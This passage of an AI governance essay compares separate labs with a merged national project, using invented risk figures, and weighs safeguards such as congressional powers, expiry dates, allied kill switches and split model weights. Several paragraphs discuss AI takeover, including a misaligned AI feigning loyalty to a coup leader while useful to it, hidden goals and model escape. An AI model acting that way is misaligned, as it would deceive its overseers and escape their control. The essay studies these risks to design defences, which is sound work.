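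The comparison between dictators and misaligned AI is more disputed. If human takeover is a tenth as bad as AI takeover, the totals become 14.3 for separate labs and 9.9 for the merged project, which clearly favors the merger. With the original figures for the other two risks, the merged project has the lower total whenever human takeover is weighted less than five sixths as heavily as those risks. Davidson thinks one person taking over the world might be even worse than AI taking over.

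The risks also affect one another. In a discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, a commenter argued that if human takeover is much less bad than AI takeover and happens first, it might be the best available outcome, because it would end the race that makes AI takeover likely. On that reasoning, preventing coups could do harm.

Another commenter replied that someone attempting a coup has to trust AI with enormous power and can't ask many people to check on it, because most people oppose the coup. An attempt would therefore make it easier for a misaligned system to take over. If the AI did hand power to the coup's leader, it was probably well aligned, and AI takeover would have been unlikely anyway. A third commenter doubted that a handover would show the AI was aligned, since a misaligned system might serve the new ruler for as long as that was useful to it. If these replies are right, the 9% in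 the table understates the risk from a merger, because some of the coups the merger allowed would end with AI in charge.

Some measures would reduce both risks. Audits that look for an AI's hidden loyalties to a person could also find hidden goals of its own, and stronger security makes it harder for an insider to tamper with a model and for a model to escape.

### Safeguards that officials could plan before an attack

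Governments plan for hurricanes and epidemics without knowing when the next one will come. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed doing the same for AI, with agreed warning signs that would activate a plan, regular drills, inspectors inside the labs and a clear division of duties between agencies. The proposal was meant for accidents, theft and biological weapons, but officials could also write rules for a merger in advance.

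*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national project would need, recommends controls like those in the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. But while two American officers must act together to launch a missile, the president can order the launch alone. A project that copied the nuclear system exactly would therefore restrain everyone except the president.

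Four other safeguards would reduce the risk more. The next table starts from the hurried merger and adds them one at a time, again with invented figures.

| Safeguard added | Misuse | Misalignment | Power concentration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 7% | 9% | 18% |
| Several labs inside the project | 2.5% | 7% | 7% | 16.5% |
| An expiry date | 2.5% | 7% | 6% | 15.5% |
| Powers for Congress | 2.5% | 6.5% | 5% | 14% |
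| Allied members | 3% | 6.5% | 4% | 13.5% |

Keeping several labs inside the project would preserve people who could find a hidden loyalty in another lab's model. The competing weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore show that a government can run its own programme this way. However, each additional lab would be another place from which a model could be stolen. The law would also need to give each lab its own budget and board, because otherwise the project's director could close any lab that complained.

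An expiry date works only if doing nothing ends the project. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since, because renewal takes only a signature. Requiring Congress to approve each renewal would be better, though Congress made most of the PATRIOT Act's temporary surveillance powers permanent. The law should also specify in advance what happens to the models, the chips and the staff when the project ends. Otherwise, ending it would leave the country without advanced AI, and few members of Congress would vote for that.

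Congress would also need to know what it was paying for. Most members who funded the Manhattan Project had no idea what it was, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Aschenbrenner thinks the government shouldn't repeat that, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. Congress could also release money a few months at a time and give its committees technical staff with full access to the models. The staff would look for misalignment as well as abuse, which is why both figures in the table fall.

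Allies could restrain an American president in ways that no American institution can. Under Forethought's proposal for an international project, major decisions would need the support of six of the nine founding countries as well as two thirds of the votes. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of each founding country would have a kill switch for every data centre. If engineers could make it work, each founder would also hold part of an encrypted copy of the model weights, which could be unlocked only if two thirds of the founders agreed. The main drawbacks are slower decisions and more governments for spies to infiltrate.

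Forethought proposes a temporary treaty, with permanent terms due within five years of the creation of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The proposal is modeled on Intelsat, which did replace its first agreement. The United States began with about 61% of the votes in 1964, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped every member at 40%. But a member giving up votes in an AI project would be giving up far more, because control of AI could offer a chance to rule the world and control of communications satellites never did.

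All of these safeguards face the question that Hadshar and Davidson ask about any single project: once it is extremely powerful, what would stop it from ignoring its own rules? Suppose the safeguards have a chance h of holding, and that the risk of concentrated power goes back to 9% if they fail. The total risk is then:

18.5 − 5h per cent

The project is safer than separate labs under today's rules if h is above 30%, and safer than strictly regulated labs if h is above 70%. Regulation can also fail. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a single project and a system of regulated labs both need a competent government to work well, so the countries best able to run a merged project safely may have the least need for one, because they could also regulate separate labs well.

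Kill switches and split weights would probably hold up better than an audit office, because a president can't dismiss the foreign leaders who share control of them. They would also take the longest to arrange, since the nine governments would have to negotiate a treaty and engineers would have to build the data centres and test the encryption. Forethought has suggested starting such talks when AI crosses agreed thresholds of ability, with the United States pausing frontier development for a month while countries draft treaties. A month is very little time to negotiate a treaty, and a government that had just suffered a catastrophe would be unlikely to wait even that long.

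Planning for a merger might also make one more likely. Suppose that, without a plan, an attack has a 20% chance of leading to a hurried merger, and the labs otherwise stay separate under today's rules. Using the original figures, the total risk after an attack is then 17.2%. If a plan doubled the chance of a merger to 40%, planning would still reduce the total risk as long as the safeguards had more than a 20% chance of holding. Officials who opposed a merger could improve those odds by also drafting a plan for strict regulation.
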